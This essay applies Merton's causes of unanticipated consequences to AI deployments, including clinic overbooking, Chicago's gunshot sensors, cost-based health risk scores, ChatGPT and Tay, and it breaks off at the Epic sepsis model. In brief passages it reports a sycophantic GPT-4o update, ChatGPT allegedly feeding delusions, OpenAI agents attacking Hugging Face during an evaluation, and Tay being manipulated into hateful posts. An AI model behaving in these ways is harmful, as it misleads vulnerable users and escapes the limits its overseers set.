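# Why well-intentioned AI deployments produce harms their designers did not foresee

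## What makes a consequence unanticipated

An unanticipated consequence is a result of an action that the person or organization taking it did not foresee. The phrase comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Thinkers from Machiavelli to Marx had touched on the problem before him, but Merton sorted its causes. He drew his examples from Prohibition, birth control and the Protestant ethic, but the same problem arises when a hospital or welfare office installs an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help people and it harms some of them. The people responsible may say that they meant well and could not have known, and both are factual claims that others can check.

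The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a program that takes in data and uses it to do a job, such as forecasting a number, sorting items into classes or producing text. Most models today learn from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until it picks up the patterns in those examples. An AI system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window or a booking screen. Deployment means using a system on real people or real decisions, including in a pilot. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, the cost of someone's medical care may be used as a proxy for how ill that person is.

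### Merton's article

Merton considered only purposive action, meaning conduct that involves motives and a choice between alternatives. The purpose could be unclear (he thought most purposes were rather hazy), and the choice could be irrational. He also distinguished rationality from success, since someone can pick the best means on the available evidence and still fail. A bad result therefore does not by itself prove that the decision was foolish.

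An unforeseen consequence may be a welcome one. Consequences that people intend and foresee are always relatively desirable to them, if only as the lesser of two evils, though they may look dreadful to an outsider. Later writers have mostly dropped this distinction and use "unanticipated consequences" to mean things that went wrong. Catalogues of AI incidents likewise leave out deployments whose surprises were pleasant, so nobody can use them to work out how often surprises turn out badly.

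Merton thought formally organised action a better object of study than the separate acts of individuals, because setting up an organisation ordinarily involves an "explicit statement of purpose and procedure". A ministry that buys a fraud-detection system leaves a record of its aims in a tender, a contract and probably a press release, whereas ten thousand drivers who each choose the quicker road, and jam it, leave no such record. A failure of foresight also needs more explanation when an organisation is responsible. Nobody expects the drivers to have foreseen the jam, but planning ahead is a large part of a ministry's job, so when it fails to foresee something there is presumably a reason.

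Merton warned of two difficulties in looking for the reason. One is attribution. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the consequences of an action are only those elements "which would not have occurred had the action not taken place", but in practice every result comes from the action and the surrounding conditions together. As an example, he asked how much of the spread of organised crime in the United States was due to Prohibition, but he did not try to settle the question.

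The other difficulty is identifying the real purpose. People who get a result they did not want may claim afterwards that they intended it, like the horseman in Merton's article who falls off his horse and declares that he was simply dismounting. Written goals help, though an organisation's stated goals may not be its true ones. Merton's test, which relies on judgement, was whether the action, the professed purpose and what is known about the actors and their situation make sense together.

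### The five causes

Merton's original list has five items, but later writers have reported it inconsistently. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, give three obstacles to foresight: ignorance, error and "ideological blindness". The sociologist Adriana Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, says there are five but names six, because she counts complexity separately from ignorance. The two items that tend to be left out, basic values and public predictions, cover cases that the others do not.

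The first cause Merton gives is ignorance, meaning that people lacked the knowledge they needed to foresee the result. The same act, repeated, can lead to a range of results, so a planner may know the odds well and still be unable to say what will happen in a given case. Borrowing from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, Merton wrote that some results come from the interplay of so many forces that no one can predict them. Some ignorance is also reasonable, because people often have to act before they know enough, or could find out more but have other uses for their time.

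Ignorance is the easiest cause to misuse. After a disaster, people say, "If we had only known enough, we would have seen it coming." Merton pointed out that "enough" here means enough to foresee the result, so the statement is a tautology that applies to every surprise and can't explain any particular one. To explain a consequence by ignorance, one has to identify the missing knowledge and ask whether anybody had it or could reasonably have obtained it.

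In cases of error, the actors held a false belief. They may have misjudged the present situation or what it would lead to, chosen the wrong course of action, or carried it out badly. Merton dwelt on habit. An action becomes automatic because it has worked before, and people stop noticing that it worked under particular conditions. He also counted it as error when someone attends to only part of the situation, whether from neglect or from a determined refusal to look at the rest. Wishful thinking is also a form of error.

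Merton's third cause is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others. He cited Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit but promotes the public good without meaning to, so an unforeseen result can be a good one. His other example was birth control. Couples who limit their family for economic reasons also change how many siblings their children have, with psychological and social effects that played no part in the decision. When enough couples do this, population growth changes. Merton found it ironic that a strong interest often leads people to miscalculate, since having more at stake should make them more careful.

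Basic values can look like the same cause as immediate interest, and Merton acknowledged this before separating them. When basic values are the cause, people do not examine further consequences because they feel that the action is required of them. His example was Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and consumed little because their faith demanded it, grew rich as a result, and their wealth then weakened the austerity that had produced it. Later summaries blur the two causes, partly because Merton wrote that immediate interests may themselves range from bodily needs to "basic cultural values". The distinction is still useful because someone pursuing a target may listen to a warning that bears on the target, while someone doing what they feel is right may consider the same warning irrelevant.

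The last cause applies only to predictions about people, who can change their behaviour in response to a prediction. Announcing the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In Merton's example, Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the misery of the masses would deepen, but socialist agitation helped workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the development he had predicted. A self-defeating prediction like this one fails because people act on it, while a self-fulfilling prediction, which Merton discussed in a separate 1948 essay, comes true because people act on it. In either case, knowing more about the situation as it stood before the forecast would not have been enough, because the forecast itself became part of the situation.

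Merton closed with a caution about using the list. These are factors, he wrote, and none of them explains any concrete case by itself.

### An invented clinic

In a hypothetical clinic, patients miss one appointment in five, so the doctors sit idle while other people wait weeks for a date. The manager buys a system with a model trained on three years of attendance records to estimate each patient's chance of missing an appointment. The booking software then puts two patients who each have a 40 per cent chance of absence into the same slot.

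Double-booking patients with poor attendance scores leaves the doctor idle less often, which appears to help everybody, but it also makes some of those patients wait. If each has a 40 per cent chance of missing the appointment, and their absences are independent, booking two instead of one cuts the chance that nobody comes from 40 per cent to 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). However, both come 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and any patient who comes has a 60 per cent chance of sharing the slot. Patients with good scores get a slot to themselves. Within a year, the people who depend on an infrequent bus are waiting longest. Several have gone home unseen, and one of them has a cancer that a doctor would have caught in the spring.

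Some of this was ignorance. The clinic had never double-booked anyone, so its attendance records could not show how long a parent with two small children would wait before giving up. There was also error. The manager had seen double-booking work at a dental practice, where check-ups are short and the dentist soon makes up a late start. The attendance records were also a poor proxy for reliability, because staff had logged patients as absent even when they had phoned to cancel and could not get through.

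Immediate interest was one reason the manager never asked for a figure on waiting times. The clinic's funding depended on a figure for idle hours, due in June, and the manager watched that figure fall every week. The head nurse had no stake in the June figure, but she was influenced by a basic value. She believed that an empty appointment wrongs somebody in pain and that filling it was simply right, so when a receptionist mentioned the crowding, it sounded to her like a defence of waste.

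The predictions also affected whether patients came. Patients who had waited two hours stopped coming, and when the vendor retrained the model on the new records, their absences confirmed its earlier scores. On other days the receptionist telephoned everyone on the high-risk list to remind them. They came, so the predictions were wrong and the waiting room was at its fullest. Removing any one of these causes would reduce the harm but probably not eliminate it.

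Real clinics do something close to this. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* describes scheduling systems that use machine learning to estimate each patient's chance of showing up, a technique it calls *predictive overbooking*. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* explains how it can go wrong. The software looks for the schedule with the best score, which is a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. If the patients with the highest risk of absence come largely from one demographic group, the software disproportionately places that group in overbooked slots, where they wait longer. Black patients in the United States can face waits 30 per cent longer than other patients, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a release from INFORMS, a professional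 body for operations research. That figure does not separate the effect of overbooking from the effects of everything else about where people get their care, which is Merton's problem of attribution again.

### Unintended and unanticipated

Samorani's weighted sum includes waiting time. Whoever designs such a schedule knows that some patients will have to wait, does not want them to, and gives their waiting time a weight. The waiting is therefore unintended but anticipated. However, the sum does not account for which patients wait.

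The policy scholar Frank de Zwart argued in 2015, in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, that social science had lost the means to make this distinction. He set out the possibilities in a table, which Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones*, reprint and then try to improve. With descriptions in place of de Zwart's letters, it looks like this:

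| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The planned result | Permitted outcome: unwanted, foreseen and accepted |
| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | Surprise |

One cell is empty because nobody can intend a result without having it in mind. De Zwart was interested in the top-right cell, which holds consequences that are anticipated but not intended. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects does not want them, but has weighed them against the cure. Governments do the same on a larger scale. De Zwart's example was China's one-child policy. According to the research he relied on, its makers foresaw that couples who preferred sons would leave the country short of girls. They went ahead, and kept the subject out of public debate.

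Consequences that are foreseen but not intended dropped out of view when writers began to treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. Merton contributed to this by using the words interchangeably in his later and much more widely read book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*. When de Zwart counted, Google Scholar returned about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and about 15,000 for "unanticipated consequences". "Unintended" means only that nobody aimed at the result, but readers take it to mean that nobody expected it. Researchers then ask why the planners failed to foresee the harm, when in some cases they should ask why the planners foresaw it and went ahead. This is why Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" excuses designers.

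Singh and Kotasthane accept the distinction but object that the table leaves out size. A factory owner may know that mechanisation will pollute the air and be quite wrong about how much. They therefore put underestimated harms in the bottom right-hand cell, alongside harms that nobody foresaw, and subtract unforeseen benefits from the total. The point about size is useful for AI, because a developer can truthfully say that it expected some errors even if it was wrong by a factor of ten about how many. The subtraction is less helpful, because a net figure would not show that in the invented clinic the doctors gain the hours and the bus passengers lose them.

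They also claim that benefits larger than planned fill De Zwart's empty cell. But such benefits are intended only if intending something means wanting more of it without limit. Suppose the clinic set out to cut idle time by a tenth and cut it by a third. The extra reduction was welcome, but it is a stretch to say anybody intended it, so the cell can probably stay empty.

### Four questions for any case

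Merton's cautions and de Zwart's table can be boiled down to four questions about a deployment that did harm:

1. What was the stated purpose?
2. What would have happened without the deployment?
3. Who foresaw the harm, and when?
4. What stopped the designers from foreseeing it, or from acting on it?

The stated purpose is the easiest to find, and the relevant documents are those written before anything went wrong. The European Union's AI Act suggests where to look, since it defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Stated good intentions are not conclusive evidence, though. If the hypothetical clinic's contract promised better access to care but tied every payment to doctors' idle hours, the payment terms are better evidence of what the clinic wanted.

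Merton's strict definition of a consequence requires asking what would otherwise have happened. An automated system that makes mistakes may have replaced clerks who made more, so its mistakes are real but did not add to the total. Another system may look harmless on average because it helped most people, while making things much worse for a few. Parvin and Pollock worry that comparing the world with and without the technology leaves existing conditions as nobody's concern. A clinic that asks only how much double-booking adds to waiting times never asks why people could not get through on the telephone. This is a fair criticism of design, but the comparison is still needed to establish what a system caused.

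Asking who foresaw a harm means looking beyond the design team. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, observe that the people affected by a technology often easily see harms that its builders miss, as the receptionist did in the clinic. When a prediction was recorded also matters, because people who know the outcome overrate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). A memo written before the launch is therefore better evidence than later recollections.

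Whether a consequence was anticipated also depends on how specifically someone foresaw it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks. In 44.8 per cent of the incidents, a company had already disclosed that type of risk. But the study used only 24 types of harm, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A lawyer who writes that AI products may produce inaccurate output has not foreseen a particular person's injury. A risk's absence from a filing is also weak evidence that the company failed to foresee it, since companies have to report only what a reasonable investor would think important, and a company can know about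 a harm that will never cost it anything.

The explanation for a harm depends on whether the designers foresaw it. If they did not, Merton's five causes are the possible explanations, and usually several apply at once. If they did, the explanation must be why they went ahead anyway. They thought doing nothing would be worse, gambled that the harm would not happen, or did not much mind if it did.

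Bliss and colleagues argue that many harms are "willfully unforeseen": a proper analysis would have found them, but nobody carried one out or had much incentive to. Companies reward engineers for writing code, and universities promote researchers for papers and grants, so neither group is rewarded for time spent imagining what could go wrong. De Zwart's table lists such harms as surprises, in the same cell as harms that no amount of diligence could have revealed. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what checks the team could have done before launch, what time and money those checks would have taken, and who decided against them.

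## Effects that could not be known before use

Precedents do not always show what a deployment will do. The same act can have a range of results, and past cases also differ from the present one in ways whose importance is hard to tell beforehand. A sensor network that worked well in a town with idle patrol cars may have different effects in a city where every car is busy. Society also can't have everyone spend their time investigating such effects, and Merton remarked that an economy made up of social engineers would be no more practicable than one made up of laundrymen.

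He treated chance consequences, which arise from too many interacting forces to predict, as a separate category. The distinction is practical because people can fix ignorance with a trial or a telephone call to another city, while their only defence against chance is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Both can appear in one case. Whether a particular emergency caller waits an extra ten minutes may depend on a flat tyre, a shift change and two false alarms, but somebody can usually work out how much longer callers wait on average.

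### Gunfire sensors in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on streetlights and buildings, used to detect gunfire. Its software classifies loud noises, estimates where a likely shot came from and sends the recording to a human reviewer, who removes false alarms before the police get an alert. It is meant to get officers to shootings quickly, including those nobody reports. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a defence of the system by its seller, SoundThinking, cites an estimate that only 12 per cent of gunfire in Washington and Oakland prompts a 911 call. After a surge in gun violence, Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with the most violent.

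*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) examines how gunshot sensors affected the rest of police work in Chicago. The city ranked every alert as Priority 1, the same grade as a 911 call about an imminent threat to life, and sent the same officers who answer those calls, who seldom leave their own district. A 2024 draft of the paper reports about 70 alerts a day across the city. About three officers responded to each one and spent about 20 minutes searching the area for victims, witnesses and evidence, for a total of roughly 75 officer-hours a day. Officers' total hours did not change when the sensors arrived, so that time had to come from other work. Even a sensor that never mistook a firework for a gun would take officers away from other calls, so this is an integration harm, meaning harm from a system that works as designed but does damage in the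 setting it joins.

Topper and Ferrazares used difference-in-differences because crime and staffing were also changing, so comparing response times before and after 2017 would not have isolated the effect of the sensors. They took the change in response times when a district got its sensors and subtracted the change over the same period in districts that had none, or had none yet. This removes the effect of anything that slowed the police across the whole city. The remaining difference is the effect of the sensors, provided that the two groups of districts would otherwise have followed the same trend, that the mix of 911 calls and the rules for handling them stayed the same, and that no other new policy arrived on the same dates.

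Chicago opened new data centres for its police districts at around the same time as it introduced the ShotSpotter sensors, on average 73 days apart. Accounting for those centres made little difference to the estimated effect on response times, and neither did leaving out any single district. Response times in the districts showed no sign of diverging in the year before the sensors arrived. An earlier draft of the study, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023), acknowledges weaknesses in the design. Officers had failed to log their arrival on about 45 per cent of calls, but every record had a dispatch time, so the result for dispatch is more reliable than the result for arrival. The estimates are also less precise without the ten districts that never got sensors, although they still point to delay.

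In the published version, dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send an officer to calls unrelated to gunfire, and officers arrived 13 per cent later. For Priority 1 calls, dispatch took about 5 minutes on average and arrival about 13, so callers waited about one extra minute for a dispatch and almost two for an arrival. The chance of an arrest fell by 9 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of Priority 1 calls ended in an arrest, so the loss was roughly two arrests per thousand calls. The delay probably matters more to a caller in danger than the lower chance of an arrest. Police dispatches to medical emergencies also slowed by nearly a minute, and ambulance crews may have to wait for the police before they can safely go in.

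The pattern of delays fits the explanation about officers' time. Dispatch slowed by 27 per cent on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 14 per cent on better-staffed days. During the day shift, when there were fewer alerts, the effect on arrival times was close to zero. Each additional alert in a day was associated with about 6 more seconds before dispatch, averaged over the district's calls that day. Districts with sensors got about six alerts a day, so the number of alerts accounts for about 36 seconds, a little over half of the total delay. The rest may be because the relationship is not linear, or because something else changed in those districts.

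The delays also took several months to appear, as the number of alerts grew. A trial of a few weeks might have missed them, just as it might miss a loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.

### The argument over removal

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. If the alerts had been delaying responses to other emergencies, response times should have improved afterwards. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that officers reached Priority 1 calls, excluding those about gunshots, 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that had lost their sensors. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had cancelled the contract, called the result proof that his policy was working.

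SoundThinking objected that the project had compared a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls. Response times had also improved by about 2 minutes in areas that never had sensors, so at most 2.2 of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the removal. And the areas with sensors had far more gunfire than the districts they were compared with. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026), a critique from outside the company, made the same objection about the seasons and added that crime had fallen nationwide over the same period.

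The objection about seasons was sound, but the Justice Project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025 and still found a difference. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes where there had been sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The gap of about a minute and a quarter is similar to the delay Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors went in. Taken alone, this is still weak evidence, because falling crime would free up the most police time in the most violent districts, with or without sensors. The project's director, Robert Vargas, told the city council that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. He promised a causal analysis for August 2026, and the project has posted data and code for the original comparison on its *After ShotSpotter* page.

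SoundThinking's other main complaint was that the project had left out gunshot calls, which the system exists to serve. Leaving them out is reasonable when the question is only how the system affected people making other calls. City Journal's critic, Robert VerBruggen, accepted that too, and in The College Fix he called the delays to other calls "a fair issue to raise". But those delays alone are not enough to decide whether Chicago was right to remove the sensors.

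The evidence mostly shows that police respond faster to gunfire in areas with gunshot sensors. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that median response time fell by 1.2 minutes in a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina. Research on Chicago and Kansas City, summarised by the National Institute of Justice, also found faster responses, but police solved no more cases in the areas with sensors and no fewer people were shot there.

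Gunshot sensors may have reduced deaths among people shot in Chicago. Hecke (2026), in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*, describes a working paper covering more than 41,000 shooting victims. Its researchers compared shootings on either side of the borders between districts with and without sensors, and the difference in survival would amount to about 49 lives a year. They could not rule out chance, and calculated that reaching the usual standard of statistical significance would take about 87 years of Chicago data. They also put the chance that the benefits exceeded the costs at 70 per cent or more. As Hecke reports it, though, the cost they used was the $9 million annual contract, which does not include the harm from slower responses to emergencies such as heart attacks or beatings.

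Chicago voters backed a return to gunshot detection in November 2026 (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a ShotSpotter replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). Whoever runs the new system will know about the side effect in advance.

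### Whether queueing arithmetic would have predicted it

City Journal doubted that alerts could have much effect on overall response times, because there were so few. Chicago police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 alerts for noises that nobody had phoned in. Topper and Ferrazares report similar proportions, with about 73 Priority 1 calls and 6 alerts per district per day. Since Priority 1 calls are less than half of all 911 calls, the alerts added about 4 per cent to the number of jobs.

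However, waiting times do not rise in proportion to work. In the simplest textbook queue, one patrol car handles calls that arrive at random and take varying lengths of time. If the car is busy for a fraction ρ of its shift, the average wait is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average length of a job.

If a car is busy half the time (ρ = 0.5), 4 per cent more work raises ρ to 0.52 and lengthens the wait by about 8 per cent. If the car is already busy 80 per cent of the time, the same addition raises ρ from 0.8 to 0.832 and lengthens the wait by about 24 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because a real district has several cars, ranks its calls and sometimes sends more than one car to a job. But they show that a small addition to the work can produce a delay of the size that Topper and Ferrazares measured, if officers are already busy enough.

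Police departments had better models than this one decades before Chicago bought its sensors. In *Testing the Validity of a Queueing Model of Police Patrol*, Green and Kolesar (1989) checked one such model against dispatch records from three New York precincts. The model accounted for call priorities and for calls that need several cars, and many American departments already had a computer system that used it. Green and Kolesar judged it good but imperfect, and noted that delay is very sensitive to the number of cars on duty. A planner could have entered a guess at the number of alerts and seen that waiting times would rise, most of all on busy shifts. To predict how much they would rise, the planner would have needed to know how many alerts the sensors would send and how long officers would spend on each.

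Even those numbers could have been partly predicted, because researchers had already studied gunshot detection in the field. In 1996 the Dallas police tested a rival system for two months in one neighbourhood. Mazerolle, Watkins and Rogan (1998), in *Using gunshot detection systems in police departments*, found that response times to gunfire fell by about 7 per cent while officers' workloads rose significantly. In a brief for the US Justice Department, *Random Gunfire Problems and Gunshot Detection Systems*, Mazerolle, Watkins and colleagues (1999) counted 190 dispatches to gunfire during the trial, only 39 of them prompted by residents' calls. They warned that the technology would probably increase workloads, particularly if a department sent a patrol to every alert. They also doubted that it would lead to more arrests of people firing guns, since few would stay until the police arrived.

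Chicago began its rollout 17 years after that warning. The brief did not mention that a woman reporting a break-in would wait longer, but this follows in one step, because an officer can't be in two places at once. Ignorance therefore explains only part of this harm. The city could not have predicted the size of the slowdown in dispatch, which was 22 per cent, but it could have foreseen that other callers would probably wait longer and decided beforehand how much delay it would accept.

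### Chatbots as confidants

The use of gunfire sensors was settled in advance, but ChatGPT's users chose their own uses. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update. It later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) that more people were turning to ChatGPT for help with very private matters, which had been less common a year earlier.

That statement is about scale. OpenAI had already anticipated the type of harm. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for an earlier release of the model, described testers who talked to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, and suggested that users might come to need less human company. It said the benefits and risks needed further study. But OpenAI did not have a good idea of how many people would be exposed or what would happen to them.

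*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

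Participants assigned to use voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Those assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent. The clearest result was that, in every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This does not show that heavy use made them lonely, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show how any of them would have fared without it.

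In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and gave the same figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the numbers could change substantially. The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT helped these users, harmed them or made no difference.

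*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed in October. The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for every company. These are allegations, but after the 2024 safety document and the 2025 estimates, it is getting harder for OpenAI to say that it does not know who is using its product in distress.

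### Systems with no fixed use

It is easier to list the people a gunfire sensor might harm than those a chatbot might harm. The sensor produces one kind of alert, the police respond in one way, and anyone else who needs those officers may have to wait. The developer of a general chatbot has to guess its uses before guessing their effects. Helping with homework, drafting a complaint and keeping a widower company at night are effectively different deployments. A single conversation can also move from one to another, so testing each use separately does not cover every case.

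Rare harms are even harder to detect before release. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random group of 981 people, the number who took part in the trial, has about an even chance of containing none of them. A careful developer could run that test, see nothing wrong and release the system to hundreds of millions of people. The developer would really have lacked the knowledge, much of which only becomes available once a great many people use the system. Developers therefore have a reason to keep looking for harms after launch, and ignorance no longer excuses them once reports start coming in.

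Harms from interaction between systems come closer to what Merton called chance. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while undergoing a security evaluation. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Nobody could have predicted exactly what would happen by studying one agent at a time, but OpenAI could have checked whether the agents were really isolated.

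## Errors from wrong measures, old habits and partial views

The false belief that OpenAI's agents were isolated was an error in Merton's sense. Such errors can occur at any stage, from judging the situation to carrying out the plan, and habit or a partial view can cause them.

Error is hard to distinguish from ignorance in hindsight, because anyone who holds a false belief also lacks the true one. One workable test is to call a fault an error if a check available at the time would have revealed it. A check was available if the data existed, somebody knew the method, and the cost was small compared with what was at stake, even if the designers did not think of it. Bliss and colleagues argue that people are responsible for effects they should have foreseen, even if they did not foresee them. They also cite a 2002 report from the US standards agency, which put the cost of correcting a software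 error after release at 30 times the cost during design. Even a fairly expensive check may therefore save money.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to identify who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 per cent. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

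The score was a forecast of what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. This choice seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more, insurers keep good records of spending, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The rest of the industry did the same, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten such products by how well they predicted cost.

Unequal access to care led to unequal scores. Some patients don't get the care they need because they can't leave work, live far from a clinic or distrust doctors, and these obstacles affect Black patients more. Patients who get less care have smaller bills, and among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. A model trained on bills therefore forecast smaller bills for them, which the hospital took to mean that they needed less care. The manufacturer had left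 race out of the model's inputs, but this did not help because the bias was in the quantity the model was trained to predict.

Anne and Beth, two invented patients, each have four chronic conditions. Anne sees a specialist whenever she needs one, and her care costs $2,500 per condition, or $10,000 a year. Beth misses appointments because she can't get time off, so her care costs only $2,050 per condition, or $8,200 a year. If the hospital enrols everyone with a forecast cost of at least $9,500, it enrols Anne but not Beth. Beth would need a fifth condition to qualify, which would bring her costs to $10,250. Both forecasts are exactly right, but a score that counted conditions would have ranked the two women equally.

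The real patients followed the same pattern. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet the cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Anyone who tested only the product's cost forecasts would have concluded that it was fair.

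Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the simulation used records of how ill people turned out to be, which a hospital does not have when it is choosing. The researchers also trained new models on different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the target was cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This increase is a better guide to what a manufacturer could achieve. The drawback is that the patients chosen for illness accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for those chosen for cost.

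Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

This was an error, because the manufacturer could have found the fault itself. When the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer repeated their analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health then removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients with the same needs, which was a reason to suspect cost as a measure.

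*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have counted as a reliable measure under a conventional test of validity, and the model would have passed. That helps to explain how a competent team could make the mistake, but the team could have used existing methods to compare scores with diagnoses separately for each race. It is still unknown how much worse off the excluded patients were, because the study measured who was selected and not what happened to the others. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on a convenient measure, using averaged annual income instead of what people had earned each fortnight.

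### Tay and the success of XiaoIce

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of an error from old habits. In 2014 the company released the chatbot XiaoIce in China. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* reports that millions of young people exchanged messages with it, often when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

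Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, explained the decision on the company's blog two days after the launch. He wrote that XiaoIce had about 40 million users and that its success had made the company wonder whether a similar chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture. The team had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay before the launch. Some users then mounted a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the team had overlooked.

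Microsoft knew that the culture was different and treated the launch as an experiment, so it was not following habit completely blindly. But XiaoIce's success led it to ask whether Americans would like the chatbot, when it also needed to ask whether they would try to break it. Years of friendly conversations in China had given it good evidence about friendly users but little about hostile ones.

Bliss and colleagues describe an older case of the same kind. The operating system MS-DOS was designed for the IBM PC of the early 1980s, when one person used one machine on its own. Once people connected their computers to networks, a design that had been adequate exposed them to new risks.

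Lee's post supports both error and ignorance as explanations. He admitted a critical oversight, but he also wrote that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes. That is true in general, but it is a weak defence of Tay. Companies had been hiring people to attack their software for decades, and Microsoft could have asked a few of them to spend a day trying to make Tay say something vile. Twitter users managed it in less than a day with no inside knowledge. According to press reports at the time, some of them only had to tell Tay to repeat what they typed. A small group of testers would very probably have found that weakness, even if they missed others.

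### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that updated every patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

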